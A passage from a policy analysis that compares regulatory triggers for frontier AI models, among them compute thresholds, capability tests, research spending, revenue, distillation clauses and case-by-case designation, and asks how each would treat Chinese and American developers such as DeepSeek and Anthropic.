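The United States can also put pressure on Chinese developers regardless of their models' training compute, most importantly through chip licensing. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says the rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power from chips they could not import. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of smuggling is high. Days later, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. One of them is Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers.

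Chinese developers already expect delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Z.ai's roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. One source attributed part of an earlier delay to American companies' better defences against distillation. These accounts come from unnamed people, and Chinese companies may have reasons to emphasise the damage.

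Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement could leave American data centres with 12 times the computing power available to Chinese companies in 2027, compared with six times otherwise. That would slow Chinese developers far more than having to publish a transparency report would. It would also keep more of their models below 10^26 FLOP, and so outside the California and New York laws.

Procurement bans are narrower. New York and several other states banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the annual defence act passed that December ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from military systems. DeepSeek loses some possible customers under these bans, but private companies can still use its models.

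Congress has also considered sanctions for distillation. A House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would have the government identify foreign companies that copy closed American models without permission. Investigators could infer a company's purpose from the number and timing of its queries, or from its use of many coordinated accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April, a day before the White House promised in a memo to explore ways to hold such companies accountable. Under the bill, officials would publish a list of offenders and decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their property in the United States.

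These sanctions could affect the American hosts that SB 53 does not cover. If a Chinese developer were on the Entity List, cloud companies and model platforms would have to screen their dealings with it. Freezing its property could also disrupt payments, hosting and licences. Just Security warns of hard questions for American companies that have already built products on Chinese open-weight models, and suggests that the government give them time to adjust.

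## Would a different trigger treat both countries' developers alike?

A different trigger would probably not treat both countries' developers alike as long as regulators can enforce the law against only some of them. A trigger based on measured capability would group Chinese and American models by ability, and would still do so as training gets cheaper. One based on research spending would cover even fewer Chinese developers than the current thresholds do. In 2026, the US government chose a capability trigger for its own reviews of new models, and the models it is known to have held back that year were all American.

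### The filter defence

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that might be risky. Developers of those models would then have to notify a regulator and test them, and the results would help decide which precautions were required. A false alarm would do little harm, because the developer of a harmless model would only have to do some paperwork and testing. The EU AI Act only partly follows this design. The developer of a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on all the systemic-risk duties at once and has to argue to have them lifted.

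Missing a dangerous model is more serious than flagging a safe one, because nobody has to examine a model that stays below the threshold. Critics argue that misses become more common as algorithms improve. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, cites new network designs that need less training, such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as conventional transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

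Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, also worry that developers will stop training just short of a threshold and release worse models as a result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute, 3 percent below the European threshold, is consistent with this, but there is no known evidence that DeepSeek chose that amount for legal reasons.

According to IT之家, Anthropic's McCandlish has since said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. If so, the threshold failed to capture one of the best-known AI security incidents of 2026.

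The filter may still work for the very strongest models. In reply to backslashN, Nesov estimated that the first Claude Fable model might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods developed since make training about three times as efficient. On those guesses, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match that model today. Another threefold gain would bring the compute needed well below the American threshold.

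### Four test cases

Four cases show how each alternative would work:

- DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 10^25.
- Claude Opus 4.6, a leading American model that probably took less than 10^26.
- A hypothetical American start-up with $50 million in revenue, which trains an open-weight model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b.

The table shows whether each trigger would cover them.

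| Trigger | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU today) | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| 10^26 FLOP (California today) | No | No | Probably not | No |
| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | No | Only if DeepSeek counts as large | Yes | No |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP, all developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth of the largest training run so far | No | No | Probably | No |
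| Capability at GPT-5's level | No | Borderline | Yes | Probably not |
| $500 million a year in research compute | Probably not | Unknown | Yes | No |
| $500 million a year in revenue | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Distilled from a model above 10^26 FLOP | No | Only with proof | Unclear | Only if it used such a model |
| Case-by-case designation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| US federal framework of 2026 | No | No | Unknown | No |

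The "probably not" for Opus 4.6 in California concerns only that model's transparency report, since larger models already bring Anthropic under the law.

### A lower threshold

Legislators would have to set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover DeepSeek-V3. Renting enough H100s for a run of that size costs about $4 million. That threshold would also cover the start-up, and it would soon be out of date. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would take only about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train by December 2026, or around $130,000 in chip rental. That is less than the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. If legislators kept lowering the threshold to cover models of the same ability, it would eventually apply to university projects.

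Anthropic's proposal is more moderate. The company called 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point when it endorsed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This rule would cover Opus 4.6 and exempt the start-up. It may not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both because the model's compute is so close to the threshold and because DeepSeek may not count as a large developer.

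McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its strong models would fall between the old and new thresholds. McCandlish admits that this is a guess, because Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures.

### A threshold that rises with the frontier

Regulators could also raise the threshold as training runs grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

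A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would be more lenient towards Chinese developers than the EU's current one. When DeepSeek-V3 came out, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, based on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so V3 would have been exempt. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, it would now be at least 4.6 × 10^25, more than four times V4-Pro's total. Companies also keep their largest runs secret, so regulators would need every developer's figures to calculate the threshold.

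Legislators who want to cover a particular dangerous ability have to lower the compute threshold over time, while those who want to cover only the leading developers have to raise it. The AI Act directs the Commission to take account of better algorithms, which suggests a lower threshold, but some in industry have asked for a higher one.

California will face the same choice soon, in the first yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which its Department of Technology must complete by 1 January 2027. The review must consider "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards", as quoted by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. Anthropic's disclosure, made less than a month before the deadline, is a strong reason to reconsider 10^26, and the EU's use of 10^25 gives the department a precedent for using that figure. But the department must also weigh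 how easily developers and outsiders can tell whether the law applies, which favours keeping some measure of compute in the definitions.

### Measured capability

Under a capability trigger, a developer's duties would depend on how well its model does on a set of tests. If the law covered every model at least as capable as GPT-5, CAISI's results would put Opus 4.6 clearly above the threshold and V4-Pro almost exactly at it. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b both score at least ten points below GPT-5, so V3 and the start-up's model would probably be exempt.

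If V4-Pro's legal total is above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's current threshold sorts the four cases the same way as the capability trigger. But if a developer matched V4-Pro in 2027 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, only the capability trigger would cover the new model. A capability trigger would also cover more start-ups over time, since they benefit from the same efficiency gains.

Whether a model was covered would depend largely on who chose the tests. If the law covered models within six months of the frontier, V4-Pro would be exempt on CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, but covered on DeepSeek's own results, which matched those of American models two months old. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties would have reason to choose tests on which its model did badly, or to make little effort to get good results.

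Another weakness is that a developer learns its model's scores only after training, when it has already spent the money and may already need to protect the parameters from theft. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could help because developers can forecast it using scaling laws. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a series of limits for AI companies, defined by loss together with other measures. A company would promise to stay below each limit until it had met a set goal for understanding and monitoring how its models behave.

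Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pre-training loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share the same pre-training, so a loss limit would treat them the same even though R1 reasons far better. It would also not capture any of the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai attributed to post-training.

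Open-weight models are easier to test than closed ones. An evaluator who wants to study an unreleased Claude model, for example, needs Anthropic's cooperation. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with legal powers could demand more, but probably only from companies within its reach.

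Developers would also need to see how the government reached its results. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI has since published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If a government published results only for foreign models, its tests would be a poor basis for a law meant to treat both countries alike.

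### Research spending and revenue

Compute thresholds apply to single models, while the danger may come from a company's whole research programme. The companies Denain and Wu studied spent most of their research compute budgets on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models rather than final training runs. A trigger based on total research compute would cover Anthropic whether or not any one Claude model crossed 10^26 FLOP, and the company couldn't avoid it by keeping each run small.

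But it would widen the difference between the two countries. The table combines Denain and Wu's totals with their estimates of how much went to final runs.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
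| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 to 18 times as much as either Chinese company on final runs, but 23 to 35 times as much on research compute overall. A threshold of $500 million a year in research compute would cover OpenAI, which spent ten times that much, but neither Chinese company. A $100 million threshold would cover all three, but probably not DeepSeek at the time of V3, if its research compute cost $25 million to $58 million.

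The gap may reflect more than the size of the companies. A follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, but they call the evidence inconclusive because MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not. To the extent that followers do skip experiments, a spending trigger would favour companies that catch up by copying, the same complaint critics make about the current thresholds.

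Spending is also hard to compare. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside computing providers but not the chips it owns. A dollar spent on research usually buys fewer operations than one spent on final training, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Only the companies have their full accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs because they were going public in Hong Kong, but DeepSeek is privately held and has had no such reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how AI companies allocate their compute, with independent evaluators inside Anthropic to monitor such figures. That could provide the data for a spending trigger in America, but a Chinese company would have to agree to similar monitoring.

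Revenue is easier to check than training compute and less biased between countries. A $500 million revenue test treats Alibaba like Google and Moonshot like an American start-up of the same size. But revenue has little to do with danger. A law that used revenue alone would cover a supermarket chain that trained a small chatbot and exempt a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no customers.

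### A clause for distilled models

New York's legislature tried to cover distillation directly. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute, or one distilled from such a model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe the distillation clause as a sign that regulators were catching up with new training methods, and mention an Arizona bill, HB 4098, with the same criteria. New York appears to have dropped the clause in March 2026, when it amended the act to replace its definitions with California's, which do not mention distillation.

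The clause would have missed DeepSeek-V3 in any case. Grok-3, one of the first models known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, came out two months after V3, so DeepSeek had no known model above the threshold to distill. Even if DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 to make R1, the clause would not apply if Epoch AI's guess of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 is right.

DeepSeek distilled V4-Pro from its own specialist models, and these were not above 10^26 FLOP either. The clause would apply only if someone proved that DeepSeek had also used the outputs of a model such as Grok-3 or Claude Mythos. Outputs from most Claude models of 2026 would not trigger it, because those models are below the threshold.

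Proof would be difficult. Denain and Wu mention a finding by the testing company Andon Labs that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. They give this little weight because GLM-5 could have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web. For the same reason, if the start-up trained on recent web pages, it could hardly show that none of the text came from a frontier model.

A rule aimed at Chinese distillation could apply mostly to American companies that distil their own models, because they have records of which models they distilled from which, and American courts can enforce the rule against them. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If he is right, the clause would cover Opus 4.8 even if its own training took less than 10^26 FLOP.

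### Designation case by case

The European Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, as a backup for those that the threshold misses. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. The developer can later ask for a reassessment.

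V4-Pro is the best candidate for designation among the four cases, because designating it would remove the need to argue about its exact compute. The Commission would still have to show that V4-Pro is comparable to the most advanced models, despite the lag CAISI found.

The power came too late for DeepSeek-V3. When the model came out in December 2024, its reported results were close to those of GPT-4o. By the time the duties for systemic-risk models began to apply in August 2025, OpenAI was releasing GPT-5, and V3 was far behind. An efficient model can be near the frontier for only a few months, which might be less time than a careful investigation takes.

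Europe doesn't need to designate Opus 4.6, because the model was very probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California has no equivalent power, although designation would let it cover models below its threshold without lowering the threshold for everyone. A start-up would have to worry about designation only if its model turned out unusually capable, but it couldn't rule this out in advance. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize FLOP counts but also warn that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

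Designation also requires staff and political will. The Commission's evaluators can examine only a few models closely, and a decision about one named company invites more lobbying than a numerical threshold does.

Some American states regulate particular uses of AI instead of classifying models. Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 on systems that make or strongly influence important decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Under such a rule, a hospital has the same duties whether it uses DeepSeek or Claude, so the developer's nationality hardly matters. The approach suits discrimination better than catastrophic risk, because a criminal who uses a model to attack a company network will not comply with the rules.

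### The federal comparison

In 2026, the US government began reviewing new models without using a compute threshold. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

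The White House completed the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had not released it as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering including open models.

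The framework excludes both DeepSeek models and the start-up's model because their parameters are public. The benchmark is classified, so nobody outside the process can say whether a model like Opus 4.6 would be covered. With a compute threshold, a company can at least work out for itself whether its model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role in both setting the standard and judging models against it, and proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

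The companies invited to the White House in August were American. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) names Meta and Anthropic, and cites The Information for OpenAI and Google. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill and that "China doesn't care about that." It also quotes a comment that restricting the use of Chinese models is a separate fight over access and procurement.

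The government has gone beyond voluntary testing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. No FLOP count triggered either restriction, and both were more disruptive than having to publish a transparency report. The government could not have made DeepSeek withdraw V4-Pro in the same way, because the company is in China and anyone can keep a copy of the model.

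Critics responded that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones that seem easier to get, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Others had made the same complaint about compute thresholds.

This suggests that jurisdiction and the exemption for open models can produce unequal treatment even without a compute threshold. Only jurisdiction depends on nationality, because the open-model exemption helps an American start-up that publishes its parameters as much as it helps DeepSeek. The exemption favours China in practice because China's best models are mostly open, while America's are mostly closed.

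The same compute threshold can also work against Chinese developers when it is part of a federal investment rule. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that since January 2025, the US Treasury has prohibited certain American investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It also requires investors to report certain deals involving systems above 10^23 FLOP. On compute alone, DeepSeek-V3 would be in the reporting range and V4-Pro at the edge of the prohibited range. The rule is effective because it applies to American investors, and the Treasury can punish them.

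The comparison with the federal framework is limited because the framework is secret and concerns only hacking. It also has little bearing on Europe, where the law does apply to foreign developers and the threshold's level can change a Chinese company's duties, as it may for V4-Pro.
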